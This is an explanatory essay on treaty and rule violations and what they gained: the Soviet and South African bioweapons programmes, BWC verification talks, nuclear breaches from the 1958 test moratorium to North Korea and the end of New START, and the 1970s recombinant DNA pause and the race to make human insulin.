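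Proof came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain and explained that Biopreparat was doing weapons work behind its civilian front. (Zilinskas dates his defection to March, but Leitenberg and most other accounts say October.) In the spring of 1990 the American and British governments privately asked Moscow to shut the programme down. They avoided a public dispute because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, who was making large cuts in nuclear and conventional forces.

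Biopreparat and the defence industry drafted a denial, and Alibek took it to the Foreign Ministry. The deputy minister who received it knew that none of it was true, and told Alibek so. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders or officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the programme. Politburo papers prove that Gorbachev knew about the programme while he was denying it.

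The same papers show that in November 1986 the Politburo had begun discussing how to destroy the stockpile, because it worried that inspectors would soon enter Soviet sites under the future treaty on chemical weapons. It planned to keep the research and production capacity, and the military delayed even this limited destruction until late 1989. Still, the prospect of inspections under another treaty seems to have done more to get rid of the weapons than the Biological Weapons Convention had in eleven years.

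British and American experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts lied to them about what they saw, but the visit strengthened their suspicions. Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, joined a return visit to American sites that December and found no offensive programme. He moved to the United States in 1992 and described Biopreparat.

By then Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had begun to admit the truth under American pressure. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. Yeltsin acknowledged that the offensive programme had continued until March 1992. He decreed its end in April but left the same military officials in charge of the laboratories.

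After other insiders reported that work was continuing, Russia signed a statement with the United States and Britain in September 1992 that promised access to its military biological sites. Teams visited some civilian sites, but Russian negotiators then insisted on settling definitions and procedures before anyone entered the military ones, and demanded access to American military laboratories overseas. The talks ended in 1996 without a visit to the main military laboratories. Western aid programmes gained more access at Biopreparat and agricultural sites by paying for civilian work there. Leitenberg finds that almost no weapons knowledge or material spread to other countries.

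### South Africa's smaller programme

South Africa also broke the Convention. Its programme, Project Coast, began in 1981 under Wouter Basson, a military doctor, and used front companies to hide its work. It was far smaller than the Soviet programme and concentrated on poisons for killing individual opponents of apartheid. American and British diplomats pressed the government about it in the early 1990s, and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission held public hearings on it in 1998. A court acquitted Basson in 2002. The programme may have helped the security forces murder people without leaving obvious evidence, but it didn't keep the apartheid government in power.

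### The inspection protocol of 2001

The Soviet revelations persuaded many governments that the Convention needed inspectors. From 1995, diplomats negotiated a protocol that would have created an inspection body and required members to declare certain laboratories and factories. Inspectors could have made routine visits to these places and investigated suspicious activity elsewhere.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and tried to end the negotiations that December. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden weapons programme, while routine visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. That September, the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb for defensive research. Some critics suspected that Washington was protecting such projects from scrutiny.

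The American objection is fairly strong for a small laboratory, where a team could remove the evidence in a day, but weaker for a programme with dozens of sites and factories built for wartime production. The visitors in 1991 saw enough to strengthen their suspicions despite their hosts' deception, but Pasechnik had told them where to go and what to look for. Without him, routine inspections might have made the Soviet programme smaller and harder to hide, but they probably would not have stopped it.

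### Talks and accusations in 2026

The Convention has about 187 members but still has no inspectors. Members are supposed to exchange reports each year about their laboratories and past programmes, but the State Department says only a little over 110 did so in 2024. Russia consistently reports that it has "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research.

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Richard Guthrie, who follows the talks for a monitoring project, explains in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the group decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. Russia and Iran raised objections at recent sessions, and in August 2026 the United States queried the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

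By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, either formally or in side meetings, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the figure is a poor guide to how close the Convention is to having inspectors, because much of the verification text concerns what future discussions might cover. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December. In a video message reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance.

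Governments still accuse one another of having biological weapons programmes. The US State Department's April 2025 report found that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are violating the treaty, and raised concerns about China and Iran. The department believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and cites renovation work at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow. The renovation alone can't show whether the work inside is offensive, but the department may have other evidence that it is keeping secret. Leitenberg, a critic of the Russian programme, wrote in 2014 that outsiders could not know whether the closed military laboratories were still doing offensive work. Russia has withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and now maintains that even the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

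Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reported a claim by Russia's Defence Ministry in June 2026 that declassified American documents showed Ukraine breaking the Convention. The ministry pointed to a map of laboratories that had studied dangerous diseases. Article I permits such studies for public health, so the map does not show a violation. In May Russia had accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* says that these suspicions were reinforced when Germany failed to submit its annual report in 2026, for the first time in 40 years. A missing report is poor evidence of a weapons programme, but the Convention has no inspection procedure that Germany could use to clear itself.

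The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026) describes conflicting official accounts of how an employee of a Russian plague research institute died. The death alone is not evidence of weapons work, since plague institutes have ordinary public-health duties. But the Convention gives foreign inspectors no right to investigate, as was also true at Sverdlovsk in 1979.

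## Who gained from breaking nuclear limits?

North Korea has gained more than any other state from breaking a nuclear limit. It cheated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty before leaving it, and now has an arsenal that nobody has found a way to remove. The Soviet Union and later Russia broke three other limits and gained much less: a head start of about eight months in one kind of testing, a radar that never went into service, and a cruise missile that mostly duplicated weapons Russia was allowed to have.

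In the three treaty cases, other countries knew of the breach years before the defector had anything it could use.

| Limit | When others knew | First usable result | Main reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium of 1958 | August 1961 | autumn 1961 | American tests from September 1961 |
| Missile-defence treaty of 1972 | 1983 | none | six years of diplomatic pressure |
| INF Treaty of 1987 | soon after 2008 | by early 2017 | American withdrawal in 2019 |
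| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1992 | 2006 | a fuel deal in 1994, UN sanctions from 2006 |

### The test moratorium of 1958–61

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. Public fear of radioactive fallout grew over those years. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to police a test ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The three countries stopped testing that autumn while they negotiated a permanent ban, but nobody built the posts.

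The moratorium consisted only of each participating country's own promise not to test. President Eisenhower's first pledge covered one year, and in December 1959 he said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. By 1961 the Soviet Union could therefore argue that it was no longer bound, and it announced that it would resume testing before it did so.

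The Soviet Union had also been preparing in secret. The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) estimated that work at the test sites had been under way for many months, while diplomats were still talking in Geneva. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told his scientists in July that testing would resume. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, only the bomb designer Andrei Sakharov openly objected, arguing that new tests would bring little technical benefit. Moscow announced the decision on 30 August and exploded the first device two days later.

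The CIA thought that Soviet generals had wanted tests for some time and that the crisis over West Berlin settled the timing. American generals wanted them too. That summer Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, wrote that the United States should resume underground testing as soon as it was politically expedient.

President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. The United States did not resume tests in the atmosphere, which both sides needed for their largest weapons, until late April 1962. In a March speech that the White House released as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy explained why a country that keeps a moratorium falls behind. It can't keep its best scientists working on an experiment that may never happen, or hold large laboratories on standby in case another country breaks the agreement. The Soviet Union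 gained a lead of nearly eight months because it had prepared to test while the United States had not.

### What Moscow learned

Kennedy told Americans that the Soviet tests of 1961 "did not give the Soviet Union superiority in nuclear power". But he conceded substantial Soviet gains in warheads of one to five megatons (millions of tons of TNT) that existing missiles could carry. The Soviet Union had tested 30 weapons of that size or larger, while the United States had tested 20 before the moratorium. He worried more about the next Soviet series, which could build on data from the 1961 tests.

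The secret assessments were similar. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe, the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group (1962), found the Soviet designs highly sophisticated, but thought that Soviet scientists would need more tests to match American technology in lighter weapons. They got more tests in 1962, when the Soviet Union carried out 66, up from 44 the year before. In February 1963 a government committee, the NSAM 205 Committee (1963), concluded that the latest advances in weapons below a megaton were "not of major significance" for Soviet military capabilities. That August it came to much the same conclusion about small fission weapons, although the tests had given the Soviet army a flexible family of light ones.

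These verdicts suited an administration that wanted a test-ban treaty, and censors have removed most of the technical detail, so outsiders can't easily check them. Some American weapons scientists were more alarmed and thought Soviet designers had caught up. But the reports were secret, so they weren't written to reassure the public. The United States was also testing heavily by then, which limited how far any Soviet lead could grow.

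The series is best known for the bomb that a Soviet aircraft dropped on 30 October 1961, which had a yield of at least 50 megatons. Khrushchev had told Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, that the largest explosion would be 20 megatons, according to a Soviet memorandum of their conversation. The bomb accounts for about a tenth of the combined explosive power of all nuclear tests ever held, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An unearthly spectacle* (2021). No Soviet missile of the time could carry it. The American government publicly called such weapons pointless but secretly studied bombs of 50 to 100 megatons, as the historian Alex Wellerstein describes in *The possibility of bigger bangs* (2021). Neither country came to rely on bombs that large.

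### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

Kennedy said in his speech that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. But the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a full ban needed. According to Burr and Montford, the Americans came down from 20 a year to eight or ten, and Kennedy was privately willing to accept five or six. The Soviets had usually offered three, but they withdrew that offer in late 1961 and hinted at two or three again a year later. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", a clear case of the trade-off between transparency and security.

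In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory. Underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes, stayed legal and became routine. China and France never joined the ban and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

The Soviet Union gained better warheads and a lead of several months by ending the moratorium, and the United States responded with its own tests within a year. Together they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The moratorium had been only a loose promise, and its failure did not prevent a treaty in 1963, partly because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments into wanting one.

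### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. A large radar further inland might help guide interceptor missiles, and such radars take longer to build than any other part of a nationwide defence. A country that already had them could try to break out of the treaty's limits by adding the interceptors later.

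The radar near Krasnoyarsk stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. After the United States discovered it in the summer of 1983, Soviet negotiators said it was for tracking objects in space, although its design was plainly unsuitable for that. According to former Soviet officials cited by Koch and colleagues, the radar was meant to close a gap in the early-warning network. A lawful site existed at Norilsk, in the far north, but building there on frozen ground would have been difficult and expensive. The government expected the Americans to find the radar quickly and to treat the violation as a technicality.

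Some Pentagon officials didn't believe this account and thought the site was ideal for directing a missile defence. In 1986 the CIA judged that the radar's main purpose was early warning and tracking, which fits the account but doesn't rule out a second use. American congressmen who visited in 1987 thought the radar was poorly suited to both guiding interceptors and tracking spacecraft.

If the officials were right, the Soviet Union broke a major treaty to save on construction costs, and then failed to save the money. It offered to stop work if the Americans stopped modernising two of their radars, in Greenland and England, and later proposed turning the site into an international space centre. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and the gap in coverage remained. Even judged purely by Soviet interests, Norilsk would have been the better choice.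 This supports Hafemeister's view that the radar was militarily insignificant, though that was partly because the United States objected during construction.

President Reagan's administration raised the issue of the radar at every level for years but never adopted a penalty aimed specifically at it. In March 1987 it called compliance with past agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but it signed the INF Treaty nine months later. Koch and colleagues attribute the outcome to American stubbornness and to Gorbachev's wish for better relations and more control over his armed forces.

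### Russia's banned cruise missile

The INF Treaty removed far more Soviet than American weapons. By Hafemeister's figures, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles that could carry 3,154 warheads, while the missiles the United States destroyed could carry 856. American inspectors watched the destruction and continuously monitored the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk. The ban was permanent, but the treaty provided for inspections only until 2001.

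Within a few years Russia was secretly developing the 9M729, a new ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) gives the American government's chronology. By 2004 Russia was openly saying that it wanted to end or change the treaty, and in 2008 it began flight tests of the missile. The United States raised the missile with Moscow in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia in 2014, but Russia denied any violation. The American director of national intelligence later explained that Russia had disguised the work by running two kinds of test, each of which could look lawful alone. Russia first fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft, and then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher.

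By early 2017 Russia was deploying the missile. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty that August. Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, later called the delay "disgracefully long". He said France and Germany were especially slow to admit the violation because they feared doing so would end the treaty.

Russia broke the INF Treaty's limit with little opposition, but the 9M729 missile added little to what it could already do. The treaty did not cover Russia's ship- and air-launched cruise missiles, which could already reach most of Europe. Truck launchers are cheaper than ships and easier to hide, so the 9M729 did make Russia's force harder to destroy. Ukraine's foreign minister said in October 2025 that Russia had been firing the missile at Ukraine, but Russia was also hitting Ukrainian cities with many other missiles.

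Russia's cheating also helped free the United States from a treaty that had never bound China. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after withdrawing, and in 2024 it deployed a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. Measured to that deployment, Russia's lead in this type of weapon lasted about seven years. Many American strategists had wanted such missiles in Asia anyway, so Russian cheating was probably not the only reason the treaty ended.

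### How North Korea got the bomb

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, until 1992. It told the inspectors it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but the samples they took showed that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

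The inspectors had caught North Korea breaking nuclear limits about 14 years before its first nuclear test. The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but a war could have killed enormous numbers of people in Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. Instead, it negotiated the Agreed Framework in 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under inspection in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

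The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on a second route to the bomb, through enriched uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it declared that it had left the treaty, claiming that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had used up the rest in 1993. It then extracted enough plutonium for several bombs from about 8,000 fuel rods stored under the freeze, and it tested its first bomb in October 2006.

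The Agreed Framework limited North Korea's nuclear program, even though North Korea cheated on the deal and eventually got the bomb. The freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, and North Korea never finished two much larger reactors it had been building. Without the deal, it might have had dozens of bombs by 2003. The deal's weakness was that it left the fuel rods in the country, so when the agreement ended, North Korea was only months away from having the plutonium it needed.

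### What the bomb was worth, and what it cost

By 2017 North Korea had conducted six nuclear tests, the last more than ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and had tested missiles that could probably reach the United States. Outside analysts now estimate that it has around 50 warheads. None of its enemies has been able to reverse this gain in twenty years. North Korean officials often compare themselves with Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and died eight years later in an uprising backed by NATO air strikes.

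It is less certain how much safer the weapons made the government. Nobody had invaded North Korea in the half-century before 2006, and its threat to Seoul had already helped to deter an attack in 1994. The bomb may mainly insure against a disaster that was never very likely. It also gives North Korea no decisive advantage over South Korea, because the South is still far richer and has an American guarantee of protection.

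North Korea has lost a great deal by building nuclear weapons. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in 2006, and in 2016 and 2017 it banned most North Korean exports, including coal, textiles and seafood. According to South Korean estimates, exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $0.24 billion in 2018, and the economy shrank by roughly 4% in 2018. North Korea was poor and isolated long before it had the bomb, so its nuclear programme can't explain all of its poverty. But it did give up the oil, the reactors and a chance of normal trade.

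Ordinary North Koreans suffered most of this harm, while the Kim family and its circle got most of the benefits. For a ruler who mostly wants to stay in power, breaking the treaty was probably worth it. The sanctions have also weakened. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them, and it has since paid for North Korean shells and soldiers to use against Ukraine.

### The countries that stopped

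In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them, and nearly 190 have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Most of those members never tried to build a bomb, so a better comparison is with the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes in Maas's count. Nine countries have a nuclear arsenal today, so 22 to 29 of those programmes left no lasting arsenal. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil stopped before building any.

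The treaty was only one reason these countries went without nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend some of them and threatened to abandon others, and several decided that a bomb would cost too much or alarm their neighbours. North Korea's success in building one has mostly not changed their minds. Japan and South Korea, the countries North Korea threatens most directly, have not built a bomb, although most South Koreans regularly say in polls that they would like one.

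### Does cheating make treaties pointless?

Koch and colleagues, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish research group near Washington, examined four cases, including Krasnoyarsk and North Korea. They think the outcome depends heavily on which side cares more, and that the violator usually wants the weapon badly while those enforcing the rule have other priorities and grow tired. Koch and colleagues quote the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control works only between states that do not need it.

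The institute's more recent symposium, *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (Trachtenberg, 2026), goes further. Its moderator, a former Pentagon official, suggests thanking arms control agreements for their service and retiring them. Susan Koch, a speaker, discussed four cases of noncompliance and noted that only one, Krasnoyarsk, had ended well. She conceded that critics might call her sample skewed because she had chosen only cases of noncompliance. This is a serious limitation, since such a sample can't show how often agreements are broken.

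Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply that cheating does less damage than people assume. The Krasnoyarsk radar did not destroy the missile-defence treaty or prevent the INF Treaty, and North Korea's withdrawal did not start a rush for nuclear weapons. They add that a violated treaty can still be worth keeping for the information it provides. Observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, helped the United States respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014. They recommend a proportionate response to violations, preferably one that keeps the agreement in place.

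Their argument about the wider effects of cheating is persuasive, but it is weaker for the countries closest to a successful cheat. South Korea still faces a nuclear-armed North Korea, even though countries such as Brazil have no bomb. The INF Treaty also fits their argument less well than Krasnoyarsk does. The United States stayed in the treaty and complained for years, much as they advise, but Russia carried on until it had the missile.

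Russia's record on New START suggests that its willingness to cheat depended on the treaty. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Ford writes that American reports consistently found Russia in compliance with it up to 2020, while Russia was building and deploying the 9M729. New START had regular inspections during most of that time, whereas the INF Treaty had none. New START also capped weapons that the United States could easily have built more of. Either reason could have made cheating on it less attractive.

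### After New START

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia then refused to resume them, and in January 2023 the United States declared that Russia was not complying with the treaty. President Putin suspended Russia's participation the following month but said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe them for another year after the treaty expired.

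Ford told Trachtenberg's symposium that the proposed extension was a trap, because it would stop the United States from deploying the additional weapons that American strategists had recently agreed it needed to deter Russia and China at once. The opposite worry is that the United States and Russia could both quickly load spare warheads onto missiles they already have, so neither would gain much from the end of the limits.

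New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, leaving no agreed cap on the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. President Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty instead of an extension. Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This arrangement resembles the 1958 testing moratorium, which also relied on parallel promises without inspectors. Each country can still use satellites and other national technical means to count the other's missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside each missile.

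In October 2025 Trump also said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin told his officials to draft proposals for possible Russian tests. When New START expired, North Korea was still the only country that had openly exploded a nuclear device since 1998.

The day after the New START treaty expired, an American official accused China of secretly carrying out a small nuclear explosion in June 2020. China denied it, and the international body that monitors tests said its data did not confirm the claim. A very small explosion in a large underground cavity might well escape detection. But the United States has held more than 1,000 tests and China about 45, so China has more to learn from new tests, and an open return to testing could shrink the American lead.

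## Did the recombinant DNA pause cost the scientists who kept it?

In July 1974, eleven American scientists publicly asked their colleagues around the world to stop doing certain experiments with genes, and as far as anyone knows, everybody did. No treaty required it, and nobody inspected the laboratories. The scientists who kept the pause lost very little during the roughly seven months it lasted. Some of them lost more under the safety rules that replaced it, which lasted for years. In 1978 Genentech, a small company whose method largely escaped those rules, beat two university teams to making human insulin in bacteria.

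### What the scientists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have assembled from the genes of different organisms. Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) worked out the standard method in 1973. They cut DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that break it at particular sequences. They then joined the pieces with ligase, an enzyme that repairs breaks in a DNA strand, as Cohen explains in *The Manipulation of Genes*. The foreign gene goes into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. If the process works, the bacteria also make the protein that the gene codes for.

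The usual host for recombinant DNA was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had planned to join DNA from a monkey virus linked to tumours to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course in 1971. One of the instructors, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and telephoned Berg, who postponed the work because he couldn't be sure his staff would be safe. Many of the people taking up such work were biochemists, who tended to treat viruses as chemicals and had not learned the safety habits of microbiologists, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

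### A seven-month pause

In 1973 researchers at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg. In a letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), his committee asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, such as those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other viruses. The committee asked scientists only to think carefully before putting ordinary animal genes into bacteria. It acknowledged that its concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay some worthwhile research.

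Cohen and Boyer, who were among those with the most to lose from a pause, both signed the letter asking for it.

The committee had also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The organisers invited about 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen of those invited were reporters, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over. According to the meeting's published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), a main question was whether to end the pause. Most participants wanted to resume work under strict safeguards. On the day they finished, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research of this kind, adopted their draft as interim rules.

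Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, counts the moratorium as lasting two years, because the NIH did not issue full guidelines until June 1976. Even if the pause lasted that long, molecular biologists made progress during it. Walter Gilbert and Allan Maxam at Harvard, and Frederick Sanger and Alan Coulson in Cambridge, England, found much faster ways to read DNA. Har Gobind Khorana's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built an artificial gene from chemicals. Gilbert, Sanger and Berg shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1980.

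### Whom the 1976 guidelines bound

The NIH graded experiments by risk and set two kinds of protection for each. Physical containment ran from P1 to P4. P1 was ordinary good laboratory practice, P3 required keeping the whole laboratory at lower air pressure than its surroundings so that air would not leak out, and P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3 and relied on weakened bacteria. At EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 used the same bacteria, but scientists also had to test their safety by feeding them to animals.

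Natural human genes needed P4, which Stern compares to a military germ-warfare laboratory. Very few places qualified.

The guidelines applied to research with NIH money, and the NIH could enforce them by withdrawing grants. Private companies did not have to follow them, but many did so voluntarily, according to *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper Cook-Deegan wrote for a US government ethics commission. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none became law. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped recombinant DNA work in the city for several months, until early 1977, which held up scientists at Harvard but not their rivals in California.

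The NIH loosened the guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated. Donald Fredrickson, its director at the time, called his memoir's chapter on 1979 to 1981 "Winding Down".

### The uncertified plasmid

At the time, people with diabetes injected insulin from cattle and pigs, which gave some of them allergic reactions. Bacteria carrying the human insulin gene might produce a better insulin. Gilbert's laboratory at Harvard and a UCSF team under William Rutter and Howard Goodman both started with the rat gene, which they could study at a lower level of containment than the human gene.

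Axel Ullrich, who worked in Goodman's laboratory, wanted to use a plasmid called pBR322 because it was easier to work with than the older ones. The NIH's committee approved it in January 1977, but the guidelines also required the director to certify it. Ullrich heard by telephone that the plasmid had been approved and began using it. He later said he hadn't known the difference between approval and certification. The team knew by 4 February but kept analysing the bacteria until at least 3 March. Ullrich destroyed them on 19 March. The team said it then repeated the work with another plasmid, pMB9, which the NIH certified on 18 April. On 23 May Rutter and Goodman announced their success to the press and did not mention the violation.

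The journalist Nicholas Wade telephoned the NIH about it in early September and exposed it in *Science* on the 30th. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the Californians had worked so fast when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer on similar experiments. Senators questioned Rutter and Boyer that November. The university and the NIH both investigated and took no further action.

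Years later, the University of California sued the drug company Eli Lilly over insulin patents. In a 1995 judgment that Cook-Deegan reprints, a federal judge found that the team's published gene sequences had come from the forbidden plasmid, not the repeat experiment. Goodman had offered the rat gene to Lilly on 9 March 1977. His notes of a call to Genentech six days later read: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge also thought that Rutter had not been candid when he told the senators that the work had nothing to do with commerce.

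On appeal, Judge Lourie (1997), in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, overturned the university's punishment. He ruled that breaking the NIH's guidelines did not make the patent unenforceable, because the choice of plasmid would not have mattered to the patent office. The university still lost, because it had claimed the human gene as well as the rat gene it had described.

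If the 1995 judge was right about the sequences, the violation saved the UCSF team three or four weeks. Ullrich's first attempt took about six and a half weeks. At the same pace, an attempt that followed the rules and began on 18 April would have succeeded in early June, and the team submitted its paper on 9 May. The gain was smaller if practice would have made the second attempt quicker. Harvard did not get bacteria to make rat insulin until 1978, so the UCSF team would almost certainly have won this part of the race anyway. The violation also posed little danger. Tests finished that May suggested that pBR322 was safer than the plasmid the team had switched to.

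Hiding the violation may have mattered more than committing it. In the spring of 1977, Congress seemed likely to pass a law on recombinant DNA. Cook-Deegan thinks news of the violation might have led to much stricter legislation, but that prompt disclosure might equally have shown that the system worked. If the news would have led to stricter legislation, the team's silence benefited the whole field, including the rivals who had kept the rules.

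### A gene built from chemicals

Boyer had meanwhile founded Genentech with Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist. They paid Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles, to build genes from ordinary laboratory chemicals. Scientists already knew the order of the amino acids in human insulin, so Itakura could design DNA that coded for them without handling a human gene. Khorana's artificial gene had taken 24 researchers nine years to build, but Itakura cut the time to weeks.

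They practised on somatostatin, a simpler hormone. Riggs and Itakura had asked the NIH to fund this work, and it had refused. In August 1977 their bacteria made somatostatin, the first time anyone had got bacteria to make a human protein. Insulin was harder because it has two chains, of 21 and 30 amino acids. The team produced the chains separately, purified them and joined them. It had human insulin on 24 August 1978 and announced the result in September.

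Stern explains that the guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so Genentech's scientists needed only minimal precautions and could work in a rented warehouse. The university teams copied their genes from natural messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions for making a protein, and they had to leave the country to do this with human material. The biotechnology company Biogen paid for Gilbert and three colleagues to work for a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre. They had done much of the work when they discovered that their genetic material was contaminated, and they did not have time to start again. Ullrich went to a Lilly laboratory in France, where the rules were slightly looser, but contamination during the journey helped ruin his experiments too.

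| Team | Source of the human insulin gene | Where it worked | Result in 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genentech and City of Hope | built from chemicals | ordinary premises in California | success on 24 August |
| Harvard | copied from human RNA | Porton Down, England | failed |
| UCSF | copied from human RNA | Lilly laboratory, France | failed |

### How much did the exemption matter?

The rules hurt Harvard. Without them, Gilbert's team could have stayed at Harvard and repeated the experiment as soon as it found the contamination. Stern thinks that if the trip had gone well, Harvard might have made human insulin at about the same time as Genentech. He also lists avoiding regulation as part of Genentech's strategy, so the company's exemption was at least partly deliberate.

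But he gives more weight to Genentech's focus on a single goal. The company had spent over a year solving the problems of insulin production, while Harvard began serious work on the human gene only in the summer of 1978. Riggs had worked out how to cut the insulin free from the bacterial protein attached to it. Harvard had no reliable way to harvest insulin, and its bacteria were not designed to make much. Ullrich would have finished after Genentech even if his trip had succeeded.

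Money explains less of the result. Genentech's first large investment was only $100,000, and both universities had industrial backers by August 1978. Genentech had the advantage of being able to devote all its effort to insulin. Swanson told two of his scientists to go to City of Hope and not come back until they were done. Gilbert and Rutter also had students to train and questions about genes to answer.

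They copied natural genes because of those questions. A synthetic gene could produce insulin but would teach them little about how the body controls its own genes, and Rutter dismissed the Genentech project as "a chemical challenge, not a biological challenge". The universities could also have used the exemption, which depended on the kind of DNA, not on who used it.

Genentech used a loophole, but in a fairly harmless way. Berg and colleagues had worried that animal DNA might contain sequences related to tumour viruses. Itakura knew the full sequence of his synthetic gene, so it didn't carry the risk of unknown DNA that came with a natural gene. The exemption probably put Genentech some months ahead of Harvard. The rest of its lead came from its choice of chemistry and an early start.

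The lead was long enough to matter commercially. Lilly signed a contract with Genentech soon after the August result and was selling the insulin by 1983. By the mid-1990s, that insulin made up over 60% of American insulin sales. The University of California did not apply for a patent based on the human gene's sequence until September 1979, and by then Genentech had hired Ullrich.

### Why the pause held without inspectors

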